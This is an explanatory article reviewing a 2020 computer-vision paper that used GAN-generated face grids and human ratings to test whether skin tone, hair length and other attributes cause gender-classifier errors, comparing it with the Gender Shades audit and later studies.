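# Causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis: the 2020 paper by Balakrishnan, Xiong, Xia and Perona

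## What problem was the paper trying to solve?

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) is a computer vision paper about how to find out why face analysis software makes more mistakes on some people than on others. Balakrishnan, Xiong, Xia and Perona generated artificial faces that differed in chosen attributes, such as skin tone or hair length, and ran two gender classifiers on them. Perceived gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all affected the error rates, but skin tone had a negligible effect. This seems to conflict with an influential 2018 audit of commercial systems, which found by far the most errors on darker-skinned women.

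Guha Balakrishnan, Yuanjun Xiong, Wei Xia and Pietro Perona wrote the paper. All four list Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as an affiliation; Balakrishnan also worked at MIT and Perona at Caltech. The paper has three versions. The longest went up on the preprint server arXiv on 13 July 2020. A shorter one, with much of the detail in a supplement, appeared in the proceedings of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), held from 23 to 28 August 2020. The third, under the same title, is a chapter of the 2021 book *Deep Learning-Based Face Analytics*, edited by Nalini Ratha, Vishal Patel and Rama Chellappa.

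A gender classifier labels a photograph of a face male or female. Typically it computes a score for how likely one of the labels is, then uses a threshold to choose between them. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, list uses including surveillance, targeted advertising, image search and narrowing down a database before a face recognition system searches it. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had released commercial versions. For their tests on artificial faces, Balakrishnan and his co-authors trained two classifiers themselves instead of using the commercial ones.

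Balakrishnan and colleagues define the label as what a casual observer would report on seeing the face, and they set gender identity aside. They had little choice with artificial faces, because there is no real person to ask.

### The 2018 audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how well three commercial gender classifiers performed on different groups of people. They first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A system tested on such a collection can do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good overall score.

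So they built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), which contained official portraits of 1,270 members of the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin type for each person on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Each of the four groups of skin type and gender made up 21% to 30% of the benchmark.

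In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran the portraits through the classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer vision company based in China. These are the error rates they reported for each group:

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
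| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The overall error rates, from 6.3% for Microsoft to 12.1% for IBM, don't show this. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each system's errors. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't explain its errors on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked one rival explanation themselves. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, and poor photographs could have produced the gap. South Africa's portraits had comparable resolution, though, and about a fifth of the 437 South African members were lighter-skinned, so the two researchers repeated the comparison on that country alone. The pattern held. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women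 and nobody else. (Krishnan and colleagues quote the South African figures as though they covered all of PPB, which is why slightly different numbers circulate.)

This check is somewhat weak, because only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women. It also addressed only the photographs, not which of the women's characteristics led to the systems' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, because it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the systems' training images.

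### Why a gap in errors does not identify a cause

*Gender Shades* is an observational study. The investigators labelled existing images, sorted them into groups and compared error rates. Skin tone therefore varied along with everything else that tends to differ between, for example, a Finnish parliamentarian and a Senegalese one. In an experimental study, the investigator changes one attribute and holds the others fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that medicine and the social sciences have long used experiments. They cite a 2004 study of hiring by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés and varied the names on them.

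The observational approach is vulnerable to confounders, which are variables that correlate with the attribute under study and also affect the error. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest hair length as a confounder in PPB, observing that very few of the men have long hair and almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that relies on hair length to tell women from men will make errors on short-haired women, who in PPB are mostly darker-skinned.

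Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, and skin tone makes no difference to it at all. Suppose also that 70% of the darker-skinned women in the test set have short hair, and 10% of the lighter-skinned women. The error rates then come out as follows:

- darker-skinned women: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%
- lighter-skinned women: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

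An observational study of this classifier would correctly report nearly a fourfold gap by skin tone. The size of the gap depends on how much hair length differs between the groups, and the evidence for that difference is weaker than "almost none" suggests. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), which the 2020 paper cites for the pattern, counted 72% of darker-skinned and 46% of lighter-skinned women as short-haired in a near-copy of PPB. With those shares, the gap in the invented example shrinks to 15.0% against 10.3%.

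The 2020 paper distinguishes dataset bias from algorithmic bias. Dataset bias means that some combinations of attributes appear too often or too rarely in a set of images, as short hair and lighter skin do among the women in PPB. Algorithmic bias is a difference in a system's error rate caused by an attribute of the face. Balakrishnan and colleagues complain that observational tests conflate the two, since either can produce a gap between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru improved on earlier test sets by balancing PPB by gender and skin type, but balancing a test set on two attributes does not balance it on a third.

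A gap that comes partly from the dataset also generalizes poorly to other populations. In the authors' example, middle-aged Nordic and African politicians are not a representative sample of white and Black Americans. A gap caused by hair length would change in populations with different hairstyles.

### What the authors wanted causes for

Balakrishnan and colleagues give two reasons for measuring algorithmic bias, and both require identifying causes. One is fairness, which they frame as the question of whether a system's output would change systematically if a protected attribute were different and all else stayed equal. Their example is two job applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity. Comparing group averages can't answer this question, because the groups differ in many ways at once.

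The other reason to find the cause of the errors is to know how to fix them, and it is the only reason spelled out in the shorter ECCV text. An engineer at one of the three companies who saw the error rates above might add more darker-skinned women to the training images. That will help if skin tone causes the errors. But if hair length causes them, the engineer needs images of short-haired women of every skin tone, and the added images will help only if some of the women in them have short hair.

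Even so, the three systems did mislabel darker-skinned women in PPB far more often than any other group, whatever the mechanism. A woman misclassified as a man is no better off if the cause was her hairstyle rather than her skin colour. Balakrishnan and colleagues grant that observational methods yield useful information about unequal impact within the population tested, and well-labelled photographs of a population are the right evidence for finding out who in it bears the errors. But showing that darker skin causes those errors requires an experiment.

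Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to Buolamwini and Gebru the conjecture that a classifier's performance changes when gender and skin colour change, "all else being equal". The passage in *Gender Shades* about face shapes and gender presentation is more hedged than that. The 2020 experiment therefore tests a claim that readers could easily take from the *Gender Shades* audit, but that Buolamwini and Gebru had partly disclaimed.

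### Earlier attempts to edit or generate faces

An experiment on faces requires pictures of the same face with one thing changed, which are almost never found among ordinary photographs. Researchers can edit real photographs, as Muthukumar and colleagues had done for skin tone, but changing a hairstyle this way is much harder. They can also generate the faces from scratch.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, took the second route to test a classifier that detects smiles. Gebru was one of the four authors. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "heavy makeup" and "goatee". In the space of those lists they then looked for a direction along which a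 given attribute increases. If a list z produces the face G(z), then adding the direction d for makeup produces G(z + d), which ought to be the same face with more makeup on it. They gave both faces to the smile classifier f and averaged the difference in its output,

f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)),

over many faces. Makeup has nothing to do with smiling, so the average should be close to zero.

Adding heavy makeup to faces that the classifier had labelled "not smiling" switched 12.4% of them to "smiling", while only 1.6% of the "smiling" faces switched the other way. Adding a goatee had the opposite effect, switching 12.4% of the "smiling" faces to "not smiling" and 0.9% in reverse.

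But Denton and colleagues reported that moving along the makeup direction sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the hair length. These traits are correlated in pictures of celebrities, and the GAN had learned the correlation. A switch that looks like an effect of makeup may therefore be caused by the loss of a beard. Hair length caused the same kind of confounding in PPB, but here the confounding arises inside the generator.

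Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that earlier work with generated faces relies on the strong assumption that the generator can change one attribute at a time. That requires unbiased training images, which are almost never practical to get. The criticism of the method is fair, but it is a bit hard on Denton and colleagues, who had described the problem openly and tried to reduce it. When they searched for each direction, they balanced the images by smile and by CelebA's "male" label. They inspected the edited faces by eye and discounted the "high cheekbones" direction because it visibly changed the mouth. They also proposed human raters as a next step.

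The earlier researchers refused to edit faces along the "male" label because doing so would present a set of Hollywood conventions as gender, and they advised others to avoid it too. They kept to visible traits such as beards, noting other scholars' argument that a person's race or gender can't be changed while everything else about them stays the same. The same argument limits what an experiment on skin tone can answer, because darkening the skin in a picture is a narrower change than changing ethnicity, as in the example of the job applicants. Balakrishnan and colleagues were less cautious about gender and did vary how it was perceived, since they wanted to compare errors on women and men with otherwise similar faces.

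Balakrishnan and colleagues differed from earlier work mainly in using human raters. They accepted that the generator would make unintended changes, and they paid people to judge the attributes of every face in the test so that the analysis could account for these changes.

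## How does the method produce matched faces and measure bias with them?

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* uses human raters twice. They first rate randomly generated faces, and the researchers use these ratings to learn how to control the generator. The researchers then build grids of synthetic faces, which they call transects. The faces in a transect share a starting face, and one attribute changes along each axis. In the main experiment, each transect has eight faces, one for every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Human raters then rate the faces that make up the test.

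### The generator

The faces come from StyleGAN2, a GAN that Nvidia researchers published in 2019. It was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 photographs. Like other GANs, it has a latent space, which is the set of all the lists of numbers it can turn into images. Each list is a point in the space and produces one face, and moving gradually through the space changes the face gradually.

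StyleGAN2 has two latent spaces. Its input is a list z of 512 random numbers. A small network converts z into a second list of 512 numbers, w, and the rest of the generator produces the face from w.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain the purpose of the second space with an example. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. The random inputs always follow the same bell-shaped distribution, which has no gap where the long-haired men would be. To avoid producing such faces, the generator has to learn a warped layout of the input space, so hair length and masculinity no longer change independently along a straight line through it. Points in the second space don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can undo much of the warping. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the second space the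 "style space". They found it better for keeping attributes apart and did all their steering in it.

StyleGAN2 also helps with building grids because Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a training penalty that encourages equal-sized steps in the second space to change the image by equal amounts. But the penalty applies to the image as a whole, so a given step can still darken the skin a lot on one face and only slightly on another. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, a follow-up by two of the four authors, warn that attributes can change at different rates in different parts of the latent space.

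### Finding a direction for each attribute

To find which directions in the generator's latent space make hair longer or skin darker, the researchers generated 5,000 random faces and had people rate each one for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling and hair length.

Balakrishnan and colleagues had people label the faces because a classifier also learns the correlations in its training photographs. If it tends to label long-haired faces female, a "gender" direction based on its labels will partly be a direction for longer hair, and the test will contain the kind of bias it is supposed to detect. A classifier could easily have labelled far more faces. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with a neural network that had learned attributes such as age, gender and smiling from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.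 But the risk of bias was real for Balakrishnan and colleagues, because one of the two gender classifiers they tested had also learned from CelebA.

They then fitted a linear model for each attribute, which predicts the ratings from the position of the face in the latent space:

score = n · w + b

Here n is a list of 512 weights, b is an offset, and n · w is the sum of the 512 numbers in w, each multiplied by its weight. For age, gender, skin colour and hair length, the researchers used ridge regression, which finds weights that predict the ratings well while penalizing large weights. They reduced facial hair, makeup and smiling to two classes each and used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

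The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, which divides a many-dimensional space as a line divides a sheet of paper. Faces on one side of the hair-length hyperplane tend to have shorter hair, and those on the other side longer hair. The list n, called the normal, is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points in the direction that raises the score fastest.

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested whether flat boundaries could separate faces by five attributes, including age, in an older GAN. The boundaries correctly classified over 95% of faces when the attribute was clear-cut, but only 75% to 90% of all randomly generated faces. A linear score is therefore a usable but rough guide to an attribute.

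### Building the grid

A two-dimensional latent space is enough to show the next steps. Suppose the normal for hair length is (1, 0), the normal for gender is (0.6, 0.8), and both offsets are zero. A point (x, y) then has a hair score of x and a gender score of 0.6x + 0.8y. Let a higher hair score mean longer hair and a higher gender score mean a more feminine appearance.

Each transect begins with a random point, which the researchers move to a place where the scores for all the attributes in the grid are zero. They do so by repeated projection: they move the point by the shortest route onto one hyperplane, then onto the next, and start again after the last. In the example, the point (2, 1) goes to (0, 1) on the hair hyperplane and then to (−0.48, 0.36) on the gender hyperplane. The next projection takes it to (0, 0.36), so a full round has reduced the distance to the crossing point at (0,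 0) from 1 to 0.36. Balakrishnan and colleagues needed fewer than 50 iterations in the real latent space. (They write that they knew of no simple formula for the end point, but standard linear algebra does provide one.)

Three hyperplanes in the 2020 paper's 512-dimensional latent space normally meet in a flat region of 509 dimensions. The paper describes this region as a single point, which is how two lines cross in two dimensions. If the hyperplanes met at a single point, every random face would end up there, and all the transects would consist of the same eight faces. Because 509 dimensions are left free, the starting faces can differ in everything that the three scores don't cover.

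From the neutral starting point w₀, the researchers step out to a low and a high target score for each attribute. The targets were −1.5 and 1.7 for skin colour, −0.5 and 0 for hair length, and −1.75 and 1.75 for gender. The researchers found these values by trial and error, aiming for the full range of appearance on most faces, and used the same ones for every transect. The ECCV version also lists age as an axis with only one position, which keeps the faces adult. Leaving age aside, each face in the grid comes from a point

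w₀ + t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + t₃v₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the directions for the three attributes. If v has length one and the target score is c, the necessary step is t = c / (v · n).

The researchers made 1,000 transects, with 8,000 faces in total. They used only two positions on each of the three axes because people had to rate every face. Five positions per axis would have given much finer detail, but would have required 125 faces per transect and 5 million ratings instead of 320,000.

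### Stopping one attribute from changing another

In the example above, a step of (1, 0) along the hair normal raises the hair score by 1 but also raises the gender score by 0.6, because the two normals aren't perpendicular. Similarly, when Balakrishnan and colleagues shortened the hair by moving along its normal, the faces also became more masculine. Accurate human ratings don't prevent this, because long hair and a feminine appearance can still go together in the generated faces being rated. Changing skin colour had less effect on the other attributes, because its normal was already nearly perpendicular to theirs.

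The method corrects this with orthogonalization, which replaces each normal with a direction perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes. In the example, the step (1, −0.75) still raises the hair score by 1 but leaves the gender score unchanged, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

For two attributes, Shen and colleagues had already given a formula. They subtract from one normal the part that lies along the other:

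n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This is the same direction as (1, −0.75), only with a shorter step.

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted a version for any number of attributes, but the pseudocode in the ECCV paper's supplement doesn't do what the text describes. As printed, it produces Gram–Schmidt vectors, each perpendicular only to the normals earlier in the list. If hair length were listed first, the hair direction would stay at (1, 0) and still shift the gender score by 0.6.

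Even a correct orthogonalization keeps only the linear gender score constant. That score approximates what people see, so a face can still come out looking more masculine. Orthogonalization also cannot control for an attribute that nobody has rated.

### Rating the test faces

For these reasons the researchers had people rate all 8,000 test faces as well, and they treated the ratings as the truth about each face, whatever the generator was supposed to produce. They show one face that they intended to be female but raters saw as male. If the intended gender counted as the truth, a classifier that labelled this face male would be marked wrong for agreeing with the raters.

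Liang and colleagues later tested face recognition, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. To find their directions, they used a public classifier instead of human raters to label 100,000 generated faces by race and gender, but they still collected nine human ratings per attribute for the finished images. This seems sensible, because the later human ratings can reveal errors in the directions caused by a biased classifier, whereas using such a classifier for the final ratings would distort the measured error rates directly.

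In the experiment, "age", like gender, means what casual observers report. Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish a person's inner state from its outward display. An emotion, for example, includes a bodily state and a conscious feeling, but an onlooker sees only the facial expression. A synthetic face has only the outward display, but people can still say how old it looks, just as they see the Venus de Milo as female and Michelangelo's David as male although both are marble. Raters judged gender on a five-step scale from male to female, which left room for doubt. The researchers say that raters couldn't reliably report anything about gender beyond this single dimension.

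The raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Besides the seven attributes, they judged how fake each image looked. The scales had six levels for age and skin colour, five for gender, hair length, smiling and fakeness, four for facial hair and three for makeup. A rater saw one image and answered for one attribute at a time, and the researchers collected five answers for each. Together the two rounds covered 13,000 images:

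13,000 images × 8 scales × 5 ratings = 520,000 ratings

At 1.2 cents each, the ratings come to about $6,240. The work took about 10 hours, and the raters earned $10 to $15 an hour, which implies that each rating took three or four seconds.

The raters agreed fairly well, even though they judged quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median standard deviation among the five ratings of an image was near 0.1 for most attributes. With five levels, that is the spread when four people choose the same level and the fifth chooses the one next to it. In a pilot with nine ratings per image, most answers also fell within one or two neighbouring levels. Another group of raters would therefore probably give similar answers, though all the raters could still share the same error.

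The researchers then removed images that could confuse the analysis. They dropped every face with an average fakeness rating of "likely fake" or worse, since visual flaws might affect a classifier regardless of the attributes. They also dropped faces rated near the middle of the scale for gender or skin colour, or between short and long hair. This left 5,713 of the 8,000 images. They also excluded children and teenagers, who don't appear in PPB's parliamentary portraits, leaving 5,335.

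Removing single images can leave a transect incomplete, but the analysis doesn't require complete ones because it pools all the faces and compares groups. It never compares a face directly with its own altered copies. The transects are useful mainly because they make the groups similar in other respects.

### From ratings to a causal effect

The researchers run the classifier on every face and compare its label with the gender that the raters saw. In the simplest case, the error e is 0 when the two match and 1 when they don't. For an attribute such as dark skin, let E₁ be the average error on the faces that have it and E₀ the average on those that don't. The first measure of bias is the difference

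E₁ − E₀.

*Gender Shades* made the same kind of comparison, but the meaning of the difference in error between groups depends on how the images were obtained. In a perfectly controlled experiment, the difference is a good estimate of the average treatment effect (ATE), the average change in error from switching one attribute of every face while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can compute the ATE exactly from ordinary photographs, because each person appears with only one skin tone. Transects come closer, but the generator's unintended changes can still make the groups differ in other ways.

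The second measure adjusts for those differences with a regression, which predicts the error from all the rated attributes at once:

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

Each x is 1 if the face has a certain attribute level, such as dark skin or short hair, and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β for dark skin is the change in error associated with dark skin when all the other x's stay the same. The invented classifier from earlier mislabels 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. In the invented test set, E₁ − E₀ for dark skin among women is 14.6% − 3.8% = 10.8 percentage points. The regression would give a coefficient of 18 points for short hair and zero for dark skin.

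Balakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression instead of this linear form because an error rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Its coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds of an error, where the odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises an error rate of 2% to about 5%, but a rate of 20% to about 40%. A logistic coefficient therefore shows the direction and relative strength of an effect, but it is not the ATE.

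The regression in the experiment had 17 inputs, with a separate one for each level of each attribute. For example, short hair and long hair each had a coefficient, and the effect of switching between them was the difference between their coefficients. The fitting procedure included a penalty that pulled all the coefficients somewhat towards zero.

The 2020 paper sets out three conditions that must hold for a coefficient to measure a causal effect. One is that the model's form suits the data. Giving each level of an attribute its own input helps, because the effect of age, for instance, then doesn't have to follow a straight line. The model still assumes that effects add up (on the log-odds scale, in the logistic version). But the researchers acknowledge that age and gender act jointly, which is another reason they left out children and teenagers.

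The method also requires that there be no hidden confounder, so every relevant attribute has to be among the inputs. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that an experimenter can never be sure of this. They noticed that earrings might matter only after collecting the ratings, which didn't cover earrings. An advantage of synthetic images is that researchers who come to suspect another attribute can have the same faces rated for it.

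Finally, the inputs must not include anything that the attribute under study influences. Suppose that making a face look more feminine also adds makeup, which reduces the error. Part of gender's effect then works through makeup, and a regression that includes makeup will leave that part out of the gender coefficient. The regression in the experiment includes makeup and facial hair along with gender. It's hard to say whether it should, since raters may also see a face as female because it has makeup on, which would make makeup a confounder that belongs in the regression. Either way, the gender coefficient covers only what makes a face look male or female apart from makeup, facial hair and the other rated attributes.

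## What did the experiment find?

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their two gender classifiers on real portraits from PPB and on synthetic faces, and the results for skin tone differed. On the real portraits, both classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems in *Gender Shades* had. On the synthetic faces, they still made more errors on women than on men, especially on women with short hair, but darker skin made no consistent difference.

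### The two classifiers

Both classifiers are ResNet-50 networks, a standard 50-layer design for recognizing images. The researchers trained one on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. They chose CelebA because it was popular, although they knew it was severely imbalanced. They trained each network for 20 passes through its images, sampling male and female faces with equal probability to avoid favoring either label.

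The experiment tested no commercial systems on the synthetic faces. The chart at the front of the paper shows three commercial systems, labelled A, B and C, next to the two ResNets, but only in the half about PPB, and their numbers come from *Gender Shades*.

The researchers left out commercial systems for two reasons. Anyone can retrain a ResNet-50, whereas a company can change its product without notice, and the researchers' own classifiers showed biases on PPB comparable to those of the commercial systems. The ECCV version gives only the first reason, reproducibility, which is the better one. The paper's premise is that the cause of a gap on PPB can't be determined from the gap alone, so two systems could show the same gap for different reasons. The similar errors on PPB are therefore only weak evidence that the commercial systems would have behaved like the ResNets on synthetic faces.

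### The test faces

After the researchers had removed the fake-looking, ambiguous and young faces, 5,335 of the 8,000 synthetic faces remained. "Ambiguous" meant an average rating between 0.4 and 0.6 for gender or skin colour, or between 0.3 and 0.5 for hair length, on a scale from 0 to 1. (VentureBeat's *Researchers propose problematic method of using synthetic faces to test algorithms* wrongly gives PPB as the source of these 5,335 images. PPB has only 1,270 portraits.)

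The main analysis therefore excludes a nonrandom third of the faces. It leaves out those whose gender people found hard to judge, and classifiers presumably make many of their mistakes on such faces. For skin tone, the pruning makes the test more sensitive, because an effect is easier to detect between clearly light and clearly dark skin. The label "long hair" is slightly misleading, since the grid ran only from short to medium-length hair.

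The researchers compared the synthetic faces with PPB, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. In all three collections of photographs, women tended to be younger than men and to have longer hair. Hair length was also correlated with skin tone among people of the same gender. Among the synthetic faces, more men had medium or long hair, fewer women had very long hair, and hair length was much less strongly correlated with skin tone. The researchers deliberately matched PPB by using mostly adult faces with either light or dark skin. Beards and makeup were unevenly divided between men and women, as in the photographs.

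The better balance of the synthetic faces matters most for the groups that are rare in PPB, namely light-skinned women with short hair and men with long hair. If the eight combinations of gender, skin tone and hair length were equally common among the 5,335 synthetic faces, each would have about 667 faces.

### Errors by group

The researchers tested the two classifiers on their own replica of PPB as well as on the transects. The main results compare as follows:

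| Comparison | PPB | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Dark and light skin | Most errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent difference within groups of the same gender and hair length |
| Short and long hair among women | Too few light-skinned women with short hair for a reliable comparison | More errors on women with short hair |
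| Short and long hair among men | Too few men with long hair for a reliable comparison | Almost no difference |

The error rates on synthetic faces were similar to or higher than those on PPB. This was especially useful for men, because both ResNets made some errors on synthetic men and the researchers could therefore compare men with different attributes. When a classifier makes no mistakes on a group, as Microsoft's did on lighter-skinned men in *Gender Shades*, researchers can't use its results to learn what makes a face in that group harder to classify.

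Balakrishnan and colleagues isolated skin tone by comparing groups that matched on every other attribute they had deliberately varied. For example, they compared dark-skinned and light-skinned women with short hair, then did the same for women with long hair and for men with each hair length. Error rates were similar for dark-skinned and light-skinned groups. In the equivalent comparison for gender, error rates were higher for women than for men.

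This doesn't rule out a small effect of skin tone. If two groups have 667 faces each and the classifier mislabels about 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 3 percentage points either way. The comparison could therefore easily miss a true difference of 2 points. But it would almost certainly detect a gap like those in *Gender Shades*, where the smallest difference between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was 19 points, for Microsoft's system.

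### The relative importance of the attributes

The researchers then fitted the logistic regression to each classifier's errors. In order of the size of their coefficients, from largest to smallest, the attributes were:

1. facial hair
2. gender
3. hair length
4. makeup
5. age and facial expression, whose levels were interspersed
6. skin tone

The chart of the coefficients runs from −1.5 to 1.5. For an attribute with two levels, such as short and long hair, the fitting procedure tends to produce two coefficients of about the same size with opposite signs, so the effect of switching levels is about twice the size of either coefficient. For example, if the coefficients were 0.5 for short hair and −0.5 for long hair, switching from long to short would raise an error rate of 5% to about 12.5%.

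The researchers refitted the model on 1,000 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty. They report significant effects of facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age, and a negligible effect of skin colour. They report this for both classifiers, so training on the better-balanced FairFace apparently didn't remove the other effects. They don't list facial expression among the significant attributes, although a serious expression had a larger coefficient than any age level except "senior".

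The regression assumes that effects add up. This assumption fails for hair length, which mattered for women but hardly for men in the comparison of groups, so the single coefficient for hair length blends two different effects. The coefficient for facial hair is probably a poor measure of its effect for women, because beards are much more common on the men.

A skin tone coefficient near zero could also hide effects in opposite directions. For example, if dark skin made women harder to classify and men easier, the two effects could cancel out in the regression. They would still show up in the comparison of groups, which separated women and men. The group comparison is therefore an important check on the regression, but it covers only gender and hair length, so both analyses could still miss an effect of skin tone limited to older people or to women without makeup.

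### Age and the decision threshold

The researchers looked at age separately and included the children and teenagers they had left out of the main analysis. Both classifiers tended to make fewer errors on young to middle-aged adults than on children, teenagers and seniors. The difference in error between women and men was fairly steady from young adulthood to middle age but changed among the youngest and oldest faces.

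The classifier trained on CelebA often labelled young boys and babies female when the raters had seen them as male. This result is probably based on few faces, because the transects were meant to show adults and the pruned set contained only 378 children and teenagers. The raters' judgments may also mean less for babies, whose faces give few clues to their gender.

The analysis by age also shows that the errors depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a label. With the usual threshold of 0.5, both classifiers made more errors on women. The researchers repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.8, chosen to minimize the overall error. A high score probably means "male", so raising the threshold would make the classifier label fewer women male and more men female.

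The best threshold was far from 0.5, which suggests that the classifiers leaned towards "male" on the synthetic faces despite being trained on equal numbers of men and women. An engineer could reduce this bias by changing the threshold, without collecting new photographs. The higher error rate on women therefore depends partly on the threshold, and Balakrishnan and colleagues don't specify which one they used for the main results.

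### The authors' explanation and advice

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement between PPB and the transects to hair length, the confounder they had suspected. In their explanation, the classifiers tend to label short-haired women as male, and in PPB this looks like an effect of skin tone.

The explanation fits the results on synthetic faces, but if Muthukumar and colleagues' counts are right, the difference between short and long hair cannot account for the whole gap in *Gender Shades*. They found that 72% of the darker-skinned women in PPB had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. If only this difference mattered, the error rate for darker-skinned women would be at most about 1.6 times (72 ÷ 46) that for lighter-skinned women. In *Gender Shades* it was roughly 5 to 12 times as high. Differences in makeup or in exactly how short the hair was could add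 to the gap.

Balakrishnan and his colleagues base their advice to engineers on this explanation. They recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training images, along with children, teenagers and possibly seniors, rather than just adding dark-skinned women.

The results best support the advice to add images of short-haired women. The case for adding images of long-haired men is weaker, because hair length made almost no difference to the errors on men. The researchers suspect that a flaw in the synthetic faces hid an effect, but they didn't demonstrate one. They also didn't retrain the classifiers with the recommended images to see whether the errors went down.

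### Unwanted beards and earrings

The flaw is that when the researchers lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard, perhaps because long-haired men in its training photographs tended to have beards. A beard is a strong sign that a face is male, so the added beards may have offset any difficulty the longer hair caused in classifying the men, leaving the error rate about the same.

Raters had judged facial hair on every face, so the regression could adjust for beards. But it used a single coefficient for hair length across both genders, so it couldn't show the effect of long hair on men in particular. The existing ratings would allow a better test, such as comparing clean-shaven men who have long hair with clean-shaven men who have short hair.

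Earrings are a more serious problem for the finding about skin tone. When the researchers changed a dark-skinned face from male to female, the generator tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier might use earrings as a cue and so do disproportionately well on dark-skinned women.

This could hide an effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier mislabels 8% of light-skinned women and 12% of dark-skinned women when none of them wear earrings. Suppose also that the generator puts earrings on half of the dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned women, and that the classifier mislabels 4% of the women with earrings. The error rate for all dark-skinned women is then 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%, the same as for light-skinned women. Skin tone would seem to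 make no difference, even though it raised the error rate by half among women without earrings.

The researchers don't report how many faces had earrings or how the classifiers responded to them, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened. They suggest that ratings of earrings could also help keep the generator from adding them.

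## Do the objections and later studies support the conclusion?

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan and his co-authors conclude that skin tone has little effect on gender classifiers, and that the gap in PPB probably comes from a correlation between skin tone and hair length. Tests on real photographs fit the conclusion about skin tone fairly well, but suggest that hair length explains only a small part of the gap.

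### Skin tone and hair in real photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues, most of them at IBM, had tested both explanations in 2018 on their near-copy of PPB. They used the August 2018 version of Watson, IBM's commercial gender classifier. It correctly labelled 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women, a gap of 16 percentage points.

To test skin tone, they recoloured only the skin in each photograph. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so they only had to change its brightness. The simpler of their two methods brightened or darkened every skin pixel by the same amount. The other adjusted the whole distribution of lighter and darker pixels to match a target, which looked more realistic but took up to a minute per image.

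Watson gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). When the researchers used the simple method to lighten the skin of the darker-skinned women, the score changed by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women changed their scores even less. The simple method caused none of them to be misclassified, and the realistic method caused only two to be.

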